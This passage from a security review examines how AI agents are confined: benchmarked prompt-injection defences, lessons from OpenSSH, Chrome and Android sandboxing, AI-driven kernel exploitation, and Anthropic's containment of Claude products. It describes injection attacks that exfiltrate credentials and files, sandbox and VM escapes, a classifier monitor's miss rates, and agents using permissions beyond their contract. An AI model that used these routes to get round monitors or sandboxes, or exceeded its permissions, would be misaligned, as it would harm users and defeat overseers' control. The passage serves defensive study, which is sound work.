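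Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Attacks succeeded in 39.9 percent of cases without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

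These results come from the most permissive setting, which approved every expansion automatically. Without updates, the first policy reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from the user's request. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Expansions made up 6 percent of updates, so they would not have interrupted the reviewer constantly. However, a reviewer who approves requests out of habit adds little protection over the automatic setting.

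Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too, but whoever wrote the rules had to know which tools were trustworthy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. It also warns that injected text could lead the update step to loosen the rules. Approval protects against this only if the approver recognises the bad request.

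*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a design that also limits the information an agent receives. A long-lived agent holds the user's personal details but never communicates with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the details the task needs and is removed afterwards. If a malicious hotel website requests the user's social security number, the temporary agent can't disclose it because it never received it. A firewall with fixed rules checks messages in both directions. However, the component that chooses which details to share relies on a prompt that the system adjusts with experience, so its decisions are less predictable than Progent's rules.

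Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one standard attack. The defence reduced the attack success rate, averaged across the four sets of tasks, from 44.4 to 4.3 percent. (Their text gives the undefended rate as 58.84 percent, but their table lists that figure as the average share of tasks completed under attack.) When not under attack, the agent completed 82.0 percent of its tasks with the defence and 83.8 percent without it.

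The same test included two simpler defences. Before the task began, one removed every tool that a model classified as unnecessary. It allowed 8.9 percent of attacks and reduced task completion to 71.2 percent, because it could only keep or remove a whole tool. The other stopped the agent whenever a detector flagged a possible injection. It allowed 6.8 percent of attacks, but the agent finished only 36.6 percent of its ordinary tasks. A low attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without the completion rate.

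### Rules that follow the data

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, adapts mandatory access control to agents without predicting the task. It attaches labels to tools that record, among other things, whether a tool's output might contain text from outside sources and how much harm the tool could do. It also keeps a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others, much like a provenance graph. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something, whether a flight booking or a bank transfer, if unfiltered outside text has already reached the agent.

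On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.1 percent to zero. The paper's main text does not name the model that ran the agent. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for the types of attack they then tested, and they measured task completion on other benchmarks instead of AgentDojo. The AgentDojo result therefore does not show whether the rule that stops an injected email would also stop a legitimate to-do list, since both involve outside text followed by a sensitive action.

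Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On API-Bank, which contains no attacks, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0 to 68.3 percent with SEAgent, and from 74.4 to 50.0 percent for tasks that needed two tools. In a rewritten version of the benchmark, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. A further test with several cooperating agents ran without the security rules, so it measured only the overhead of the surrounding software.

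SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. A wrong label can therefore let an attack through unnoticed. The labels were generated with a language model and corrected by people. The model's labels closely matched people's overall, but matched less well on tool sensitivity. For one tool that opens web pages, the model's label was "low", but people chose "moderate" because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site.

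Tracking the data an agent uses addresses a weakness of permissions set in advance. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this weakness in CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes the sequence of tools before the agent reads any outside text. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that replaces the daughter's ID with the attacker's own. The agent reads the message and grants access as planned, but to the attacker. A list of permitted tools would have allowed both calls because the task needed both.

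The graph can also connect a harmful action to an agent that never performed it. In another case, a web-search agent from an unverified source had no access to the door lock, so it asked a trusted agent, which had access, to unlock the door. Security researchers call the trusted program a confused deputy. SEAgent blocked the action because the chain of messages began with the unverified agent. Ji and colleagues tested this only as a case study, so there is no success rate to compare.

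### Permissions that expire

An agent may need a file for ten minutes and keep access to it for the rest of the day. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system, PORTICO, to end such permissions in coding agents. Each task first gets a written contract that lists the files and tools available at the start, the additions the agent may request, and the events that end each addition.

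Suppose the agent must add a time limit to one part of a program and carry the change through to a second file. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a temporary handle. The file tools won't open the file without it. The handle stops working once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent cannot keep or end a permission just by claiming to have finished.

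In the main experiments, the agent used Qwen3-Coder 30B. The first set had 17 scenarios that placed forbidden resources within easy reach. With full access, the agent broke the contract in every run. With an ordinary sandbox, which confined it to the project's workspace and limited its network access and processes, it still did so in 86 percent of runs. A workspace boundary cannot distinguish a file the task needs from a forbidden file beside it. With PORTICO, the agent committed no violations. But the same contract set the permissions and defined the violations, so this result mostly confirms that the software enforced its contract correctly.

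A second set of 37 coding tasks gives stronger evidence on whether fixed permissions suit an agent. With only the narrow starting permissions, the agent succeeded in 21 percent of runs. When it could request the listed additions, it succeeded in 161 of 185 runs (87 percent), compared with 180 in the ordinary sandbox. Allowing requests therefore recovered most of the lost successes, but the agent remained slightly less useful than with broader access.

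Santos-Grueiro also isolated the effect of withdrawing permissions. A comparison system gave the agent the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reuse an expired permission, the comparison system allowed all ten attempts and PORTICO refused all ten. Six further cases, which involved changing files, altering a project's version history or contacting outside servers, had the same result. The researcher scored the attempts in these tests against a separate list that PORTICO never read.

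Withdrawing permissions can stop an agent from finishing its task. Across 42 combinations of real software projects and models, the agent finished 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to ask for it again, and some agents did not ask. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write. If a contract grants too much, the system that enforces it will also allow too much. Instead of guessing everything an agent might need, the contract's writer must decide what the agent may request and when each permission should end, which is easier for routine work than for a new kind of task.

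| System | Test | Attack success or violations | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| AgentSandbox | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 44.4% → 4.3% | 83.8% → 82.0% of tasks |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo, model not named in the main text | 39.1% → 0% | 73.0% → 68.3% of tool calls correct, on API-Bank |
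| PORTICO | Its own coding tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% → 0% of runs broke the contract | 97% → 87% of runs, on a separate set of tasks |

### Fixed attacks and ageing models

Most of these attacks were written before the defence ran, so they could not adapt to it. A real attacker who saw one email fail could write another, or use software to write thousands. If each email had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 emails would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A rule that blocks the agent from emailing an outsider once will probably block it the next time, but an attacker can vary the wording until the agent chooses a call that the policy allows. Shi and colleagues did test an attack designed with Progent in mind, and they report that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

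The models are also changing quickly. Without a defence, only 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, a later model than GPT-4o, and Progent reduced this to 0.5 percent. Progent therefore prevented more than nine-tenths of the attacks that had succeeded against each model, but far fewer attacks in total on the newer one. This proportional reduction may be a better guide to current models than GPT-4o's fall from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Neither figure is strong evidence about attacks written specifically for a newer model.

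Santos-Grueiro also tested three models from 2026 on three tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 finished all three under PORTICO, while Gemini 3.5 Flash finished one. Gemini did no better when its permissions never expired, so losing permissions probably did not cause its failures. With full access, all three models finished every task, but GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two of its three runs. Newer models can evidently still use permissions that a task does not require, although three tasks are too few to estimate how often.

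All four systems control tool calls or information, and none of the tests covered attacks on the software underneath. Santos-Grueiro excludes kernel attacks and sandbox escapes. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but then it cannot detect tools built into the agent. An agent that can run its own code might therefore get around a tool policy by attacking the kernel, as some did in ExploitGym. A sandbox has the opposite weakness, as the cancelled gym booking showed, so a coding agent that reads strangers' text and runs commands needs both a tool policy and a sandbox.

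## What browsers, OpenSSH, Android and a kernel bounty programme show

The experiments with AI agents lasted hours and used targets that researchers had prepared. OpenSSH, Chrome and Android have relied on least privilege and containment for many years, while real attackers had strong reasons to look for ways past them. Their history also shows what attackers target instead when they can't get past a boundary.

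### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to Unix and Linux machines over a network. Its server needs root permissions for some tasks, such as proving the machine's identity with a secret key and starting a session under the right account. In older versions, the process that handled each connection kept those permissions throughout. An attacker who exploited a flaw anywhere in that process could take over the machine, sometimes without logging in.

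*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) describes how Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split that process in two. A child process handles everything that arrives from the network. It runs under an otherwise unused account and has an empty directory in place of the file system. A smaller process, the monitor, keeps root's permissions and acts only on the child's requests, after checking them.

The monitor keeps the secret key and signs data for the child, so an attacker who takes over the child cannot copy the key. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed, which a seccomp filter cannot do. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it shuts down if the child sends a request out of turn. Once somebody has logged in, the monitor starts a new child with only that user's permissions.

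Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that could have given an attacker root under the old design, three of them without a login. In all five cases the faulty code now runs in the child. One flaw was in zlib, an external compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. Some of the five came to light only after the developers had built the split, so they could not have designed it around those flaws. That makes this better evidence than a purely retrospective count.

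They also estimated the benefit from the size of the code. About two-thirds of the roughly 26,000 lines run without root, so if mistakes are spread evenly, two-thirds of future flaws should not lead to root. On that assumption, the chance that five independent flaws would all be in the child is

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13.

Five out of five is therefore consistent with both the estimate and a much larger benefit. The benefit may be larger because mistakes are probably more common in code that interprets strangers' data, and most of that code is in the child. But five flaws, all from 2003 or earlier and chosen by the people who designed the defence, are not enough evidence to show whether it is.

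The split does not protect against a flaw in the monitor or the kernel. An attacker who controls the child process can still open network connections, which matters if other machines trust this one's address. The developers changed only about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. The OpenSSH documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory, so it has evidently not caused administrators much trouble.

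### Chrome's sandbox

In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe a similar division in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. A sandboxed renderer turns a page's code and images into a picture. The browser process runs outside the sandbox and handles the network, the disk and stored passwords.

The division applies even to small tasks. When a website supplies an icon, the browser process downloads the file but has a renderer decode it and return plain pixels. An attacker can therefore use a malformed icon only against the renderer. When a user chooses a photograph in the browser's own file window, the renderer gets permission to upload only that file.

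Chrome had little history then, so Barth and colleagues counted flaws in its competitors. They found 129 that were patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008, including 54 that allowed an attacker to run code. Thirty-eight of those 54 (70.4 percent) were in parts that Chromium puts in the renderer, 11 were in parts that belong to the browser process, and the researchers could not classify the other five. They argue that more sandboxing would have done little about the 11, because eight came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and some part of a browser has to make operating system calls.

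The researchers call such counts an imperfect measure. A single catalogue entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. Plug-ins such as Flash Player also ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's permissions.

"Contained" had a narrow meaning in this count. The sandbox was meant to stop an attacker from installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs and reading the user's files. It was not meant to protect websites from each other, so an attacker who controlled a renderer could still obtain the cookies for every site and the passwords saved in the browser. For example, shortly before the first public release, the team found a flaw that let a malicious page make the renderer request other addresses and read the responses. The browser process refused requests for files on the user's disk but fetched other websites as usual.

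Google later added site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes and limits each process to its own site's data. The separate processes use more memory. Developers now assume that attackers will sometimes take over a renderer. Most of the other protections in Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* depend on site isolation.

An attacker who wants files on the machine usually needs a second flaw. It may be in the browser process, as in Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* (2020), or in the operating system. Forshaw (2020), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, wrote that Chromium's Windows sandbox had "stood the test of time" but depended on Windows itself. A new version of Windows 10 had broken some of the sandbox's assumptions, and Forshaw used the resulting flaw to escape.

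On Linux, Chrome's renderer runs under a restricted account with a system call filter. The filter is normally fairly effective because it blocks the calls needed to reach most kernel flaws, according to *Linux Kernel CVE 2017 5123*, which describes a flaw that the filter left reachable. Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes another, which a researcher found in an option for sending a single urgent byte between two local processes. Chrome never used the option, and almost no other software did, but the renderer needed the system call that carried it, and the filter did not check the call's flags. Once in control of the renderer, the researcher could rewrite the kernel's memory without attacking the browser process.

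Chrome has since blocked that option in renderers. Project Zero lists three earlier cases in which Chrome's filter exposed an obscure feature by allowing a common call. Copy Fail got past the default container filter in much the same way.

### Browser flaws in real attacks

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public) in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. They think browser hardening is working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

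Each of the analysed sandbox escapes from 2025 exploited a flaw in the operating system or in the graphics software for particular hardware, and none relied on a flaw general to the browser's sandbox. In two cases attackers combined three flaws: one in Chrome's renderer, one in a graphics library and one in the kernel or a kernel driver.

Better containment can raise the number of exploited flaws, because an attack that once needed one flaw and now needs three adds three to the year's total. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Another is that researchers recovered more complete exploit chains than before. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 exploited flaws in 2025, up from 31 of 78 the year before, and some of that rise may come from attackers having to escape sandboxes.

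Without a sandbox, attackers may need only one flaw, as happened on Samsung phones. A Samsung service automatically scanned new images, including those that arrived through WhatsApp, and decoded them inside its own process. A flaw in the decoder therefore let attackers run code with the service's permissions, which covered every photo and video on the phone. Chrome's designers had moved image decoding into the sandboxed renderer to prevent this kind of attack. Samsung's decoder also lacked several memory defences, so the missing sandbox was not the only difference from Chrome.

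A fall in browser attacks may also mean that some attackers have moved to targets that are easier to exploit and harder to monitor. Products for businesses accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, a record share, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment. Many such devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on computers.

### Android

Android gives each app its own account, then restricts it further with SELinux and a system call filter. *Protecting Android with more Linux kernel defenses* (Vander Stoep, 2016) divides the kernel's protections into those that guard memory and those that reduce the attack surface. Threatpost reported that year that most Android kernel flaws were in drivers, the code that operates hardware. Apps reach many drivers through ioctl, a general-purpose system call that almost every container in the Confine study needed.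 Android uses SELinux to allow the call but block many of the commands sent through it.

Google (2025) continued this work with the chip designer Arm by examining the driver for Mali graphics chips, which about 45 percent of Android devices use. The companies identified risky commands that phones do not need in normal use, so that SELinux rules could restrict them.

Google's early figures make it hard to judge how much this achieves. Vander Stoep (2016), in *Android*, told a conference that untrusted code could not directly reach most of the kernel bugs under discussion. Yet the kernel's share of all Android flaws hardly changed. Google put it at more than a third when it released Android 8, in a post quoted in OSNews' *Hardening the kernel in Android Oreo*. Vander Stoep and Tolvanen (2018), in *Android Kernel Security*, put it at a third for September 2017 to May 2018. Google said that hardening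 the rest of Android had made the kernel a more attractive target. The share depends on where people look for flaws as well as on how many an app can reach.

Shehada and Qian (2026) provide much better numbers in *Aftershock*. They started with more than 10,000 catalogued Linux kernel flaws whose fixes were already public and looked for those that an ordinary Android app could exploit. An AI agent using a publicly available OpenAI model did the last two steps.

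| Step | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Catalogued from January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary app might reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt or reveal memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a recent Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Used to gain full control | 17 |

The agent triggered fewer than 0.4 percent of the original flaws, but containment explains only part of this. Android leaves out much of Linux, and one filtering step excluded flaws because of their effect rather than their location. The clearest evidence for containment comes from the 114 flaws that looked reachable but that the agent failed to trigger. Permission restrictions blocked more than 60 percent of these, and roughly another 20 percent depended on features missing from the kernel's configuration.

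In all 17 successes, the app started under SELinux and the system call filter, with the kernel's memory defences on, and ended with root access and with SELinux no longer enforcing its rules. The kernel enforces all the restrictions on the app, so controlling the kernel was enough to defeat them. The researchers also adapted nine of the attacks to real Pixel phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded. An attacker would still have to get an app onto the phone or take over one already there.

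A successful attack took the agent a median of 14.3 hours and $321 in model fees. The average cost per working attack, including failures and screening, was $1,692. Seven of the 17 flaws already had a published exploit, and the researchers found none for the other ten. The agent had no web access, so it could not look up the published exploits.

Fixes took far longer. Google patched eight combinations of flaw and phone model during the study, a median of 181 days after the Linux developers had published the repair. Nine were still unpatched when the study ended. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins, so phone makers may not have known that the others were urgent. Shehada and Qian point out that defenders could use the same method to find out which flaws are urgent.

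### Google's kernel bounty

Google also pays outsiders to break into test machines by exploiting the Linux kernel. It raised the top reward from $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022. In *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, Koczka (2023) reports that 60 percent of the past year's submissions used io_uring, a fairly new interface that speeds up reading and writing data. Submissions that used io_uring earned about $1 million of the $1.8 million paid since the programme began, and every submission that got past Google's experimental memory defences used it.

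Google disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and Android's system call filter already blocked apps from using it. Google considered it safe only for trusted components. This is close to an ideal case for a defender, because one rule blocks access to the code behind most of the known attacks and few programs need that code.

Researchers in the programme, renamed kernelCTF, also found flaws in other parts of the kernel. Under its new rules, Google turned off io_uring on the main target and planned to turn off nftables, the kernel's system for filtering network traffic, from the next kernel version. By 2024 researchers had used flaws in nftables to capture nearly 40 flags, the secrets that prove a successful attack, according to Thinkst's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024). In 2025 a team used a flaw in another component, the network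 packet scheduler, to break into every target in the programme, and earned about $82,000.

Closing io_uring therefore stopped the attacks that used it but did not stop researchers from exploiting the kernel. The original 60 percent figure does not show what share of attackers this stopped, since many of them could have looked elsewhere. It also does not show what share of the kernel's exploitable flaws were in io_uring, because once somebody has published a good technique for one component, others tend to look there too. The programme publishes successes but not failed attempts, so nobody can calculate whether the success rate fell.

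Disabling io_uring still helps against attackers who copy published exploits. Google requires researchers to publish their exploits before it pays them, and recommends that they wait 30 days after the flaw is disclosed before publishing. A machine without io_uring is safe from published exploits that need it, even if its owner has not installed the patches.

The payments also indicate which restrictions Google expects to make attacks harder. On the main target, Google adds $20,000 to a base reward of $21,337 if the exploit works without user namespaces. On another target, which uses the kernel configuration from Google's cloud containers, it pays $21,000 for an exploit that needs neither user namespaces nor io_uring, and half that for one that needs either. However, Google chose these amounts partly to direct researchers' attention, and they do not measure the work involved.

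### Kernel flaws in 2026

AI has begun to change who finds such flaws and how quickly. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher describes using AI to help find a new flaw in the packet scheduler and to speed up work on the exploit. The researcher put finishing the exploit quickly ahead of understanding every detail.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists several more of the year's flaws, including Copy Fail, in the kernel's interface for encryption, and Dirty Frag and PinTheft, in specialised networking code. A company that never uses these components can switch them off, much as Google did with io_uring, but the list keeps growing. The tracker marks Copy Fail as exploited in real attacks. It marks Dirty Frag as not exploited in real attacks, but that flaw was one of the 17 that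 Shehada and Qian's agent exploited on Android.

These results extend what Wang and colleagues found with ExploitGym. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks came from kernelCTF, so people had already shown that those flaws were exploitable. The agent had no such assurance for the ten Android flaws without a published exploit.

### Attacker cost as a measure

Bounties worth tens of thousands of dollars and browser exploits that chain three flaws both suggest that containment has made attacks more expensive, which is probably true for human attackers. A spyware company that needs three working flaws has more to find and maintain than one that needs a single flaw in an image decoder, and a patch for any of the three can break the chain.

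The size of the effect is unknown because there is no control group, such as a version of Chrome that went fifteen years without a sandbox but kept its other improvements. The evidence also leaves out attacks that nobody detected, which may include the best exploit chains. A high bounty can reflect a rich buyer or a shortage of skilled people as much as a strong defence.

Costs measured for human attackers may also be a poor guide to costs for attackers using AI agents. If automation makes every exploit cheaper by the same factor, a sandbox still multiplies the attacker's total cost by as much as before, but it adds less money. Suppose, for illustration, that a renderer exploit and a sandbox escape each cost $100,000, so the sandbox doubles the total by adding $100,000. If both become 100 times cheaper, the sandbox still doubles the total but adds only $1,000. A criminal who would never have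 spent the extra $100,000 to attack an ordinary company might easily spend the extra $1,000.

An attacker can spread even that sum over many victims. Shehada and Qian had their agent adapt each of its 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel and to a neighbouring kernel line. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of about $12 for the newer version and $33 for the neighbouring line.

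But automation may not make every step cheaper by the same factor. Shehada and Qian spent about 72 percent of their roughly $28,800 on failed exploit attempts. In 14 of the 38 cases, the agent reached its $1,250 limit before gaining root, often because the attack depended on precise timing. A restriction that leaves only such flaws within reach still costs the attacker something, at least for now. Shehada and Qian expect that larger budgets would have produced more successes.

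Some flaws have also survived mainly because looking for them was tedious. The one that Project Zero exploited from Chrome's renderer took eight system calls, in the right order, to trigger. Google's automated tester, which tries calls more or less at random, had found a closely related flaw that took six calls, about two months after a developer introduced it. The tester missed the eight-call flaw, which a person found by reading the code. An AI agent can also read code, and can cover far more of the kernel than any human reviewer has time to.

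## How companies confine the AI agents they sell

A company that sells an AI agent has to confine its own product, whereas Chrome and Android confine code written by strangers. Customers buy the agent because it can read their files and run commands for them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains how it confines three of its products in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026).

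| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What the agent can reach | Temporary files that last for one session | Reads the user's files, writes only in the project folder, no network by default | The folder the user chose, Claude's settings folder and approved internet domains |
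| Where the user's credentials are | On the user's own computer, out of reach | Often in files the agent can read | In the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine |
| Who can grant exceptions | Nobody during a session | The user, one request at a time | Nobody during a session, though the user chooses the folder |

claude.ai is mainly a chat website, but Claude can also write and run code there. If that code misbehaves, it has no route to the user's computer, so Anthropic worried mostly about its own systems and about keeping customers apart. The agent is also less useful, because it can't work directly on the files on the user's machine.

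Claude Code is for programmers, who can usually judge whether a command is safe. It launched without a sandbox. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that uses the operating system's controls. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a misled agent or a tired user can still get a command to run without it.

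Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could make an exception. But Cowork couldn't work at all when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only the execution of its code inside.

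Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines that code. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the program outside the virtual machine also reads and writes files and fetches web pages, and permission checks in the application limit what it can reach. For those actions, the user now depends on Anthropic's checks rather than on the hypervisor.

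### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But within weeks of the launch, Anthropic saw signs that people paid less attention the more prompts they received, a problem known as approval fatigue.

The sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 percent, because the agent no longer had to ask before doing routine work inside the boundary. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

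Anthropic has since handed most of these decisions to a second AI model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks risky actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent's tools return, so neither those explanations nor instructions planted in that text can easily influence its decisions.

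In early tests the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

A larger experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared the classifier with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

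The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, even people who had seen few prompts missed about five of every six dangerous commands. Reducing the number of prompts, as the sandbox does, would probably not be enough to make people reliable reviewers.

Many users had already stopped reviewing their agents' actions. By mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and users approved 97 percent of the prompts they did see. Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users mostly chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing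 different work.

Once a classifier allows a command, it doesn't limit what the command can reach. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. According to Anthropic's documentation, in July 2026 users had to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves, and if it couldn't start, commands ran without it by default. Anyone who kept those settings relied on the classifier alone. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, and Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools and add-on tool programs run outside it.

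### When the user gives the instruction

Claude has become good at ignoring instructions that an attacker plants in a document. On one benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, rising to 5 to 6 percent when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. That resistance did not help in a phishing exercise Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026.

A researcher emailed an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

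The result comes from one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work in general. The model's defences failed because they check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and the network would have stopped the trick. Either limit would have been enough, because sending a file requires both reading it and contacting the destination address. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project, so somebody has to block the credentials folder separately.

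By August 2026 Anthropic had also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. That rule addresses this kind of attack, but it depends on the classifier recognising what a command does. In the early tests, the classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

### Failures around the boundary

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before it had asked for the user's consent. When a programmer opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. But it used to read the project's settings first, and those settings could include commands to run automatically. An attacker who put such a settings file in a shared project could therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude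 Code wait until the user had agreed before reading or running anything from the project.

Another failure involved Cowork's proxy, which allowed connections only to approved domains. These included Anthropic's own, which Cowork needs to work. Willison (2026) credits the security company PromptArmor with finding that an attacker could use this connection to steal files. In the attack, a document contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy approved the connection because it checked only the destination.

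Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed domains as a set of safe destinations, but it now argues that allowing a domain grants every function available there, including uploads to a stranger's account. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. Claude Code's built-in proxy still checks only the destination's name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, according to Anthropic's documentation, so users who approve a domain also allow every function it offers.

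Anthropic also concluded that companies should be wary of security components they build themselves. In these incidents, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors worked, while Anthropic's own proxy failed. The conclusion makes sense because experts have attacked the established software for years, but a handful of incidents can't show how much safer it is. People trying to get data out also had little reason to attack a hypervisor when the proxy was an easier route.

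Two reports in July 2026 covered research by the company Accomplish AI, which showed that an agent could get out of Cowork's virtual machine and read and change files across a Mac. This was possible because the Mac shared its whole disk with the virtual machine and relied on a guest kernel with a known flaw to protect it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that about 500,000 users were exposed. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described only the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder as visible. According to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (2026), the researchers recommended sharing only the folders that the user had connected, so that an agent with full control of the guest would find nothing else.

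The other report, from the company Armadin, described a weakness in Anthropic's own service around the Windows version's virtual machine. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), Anthropic doesn't consider the weakness a security issue, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the computer to exploit it.

In both cases, the weakness was in how Anthropic had connected the virtual machine to the rest of the computer. Anthropic closed the Mac report without a direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

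As of October 2026, each cloud session has its own temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. All traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the agent can't reconfigure. This is safer than putting the proxy inside the virtual machine, where an attacker who took over the guest system might be able to interfere with it. The only tokens in the sandbox expire within hours. The agent requests files on the user's computer through the desktop application, which gives access only to connected folders. But the files that the agent opens now leave the computer, so the customer has to trust Anthropic's servers with them. Some existing desktop customers can still run Cowork locally.

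### Isolation and visibility

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which tracks the processes, files and connections on each computer. Their security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the EDR software out, so everything inside the virtual machine looked like one process.

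Customers can instead collect records that Cowork produces. In May Anthropic acknowledged that retrieving event logs afterwards was not the same as live monitoring. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic told administrators that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, a service that large customers use to retrieve records. By October the Compliance API included Cowork activity, and Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how to stream events from cloud and local sessions to a company's own monitoring tools.

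EDR software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and cloud sessions don't run on the customer's computers. The customer's view of the agent therefore depends on what Anthropic chooses to record. If a fault in Cowork also affected its records, the customer would have less independent evidence of the fault.

An operating-system sandbox avoids much of this conflict because the agent's commands remain ordinary processes on the computer. OpenAI (2026) combines endpoint alerts with agent logs to monitor its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. When endpoint software flags unusual activity, an AI system looks for the reason in Codex's logs, checking the original request, the approvals and any blocked connections, then passes its analysis to the security team.

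### Azure SRE Agent

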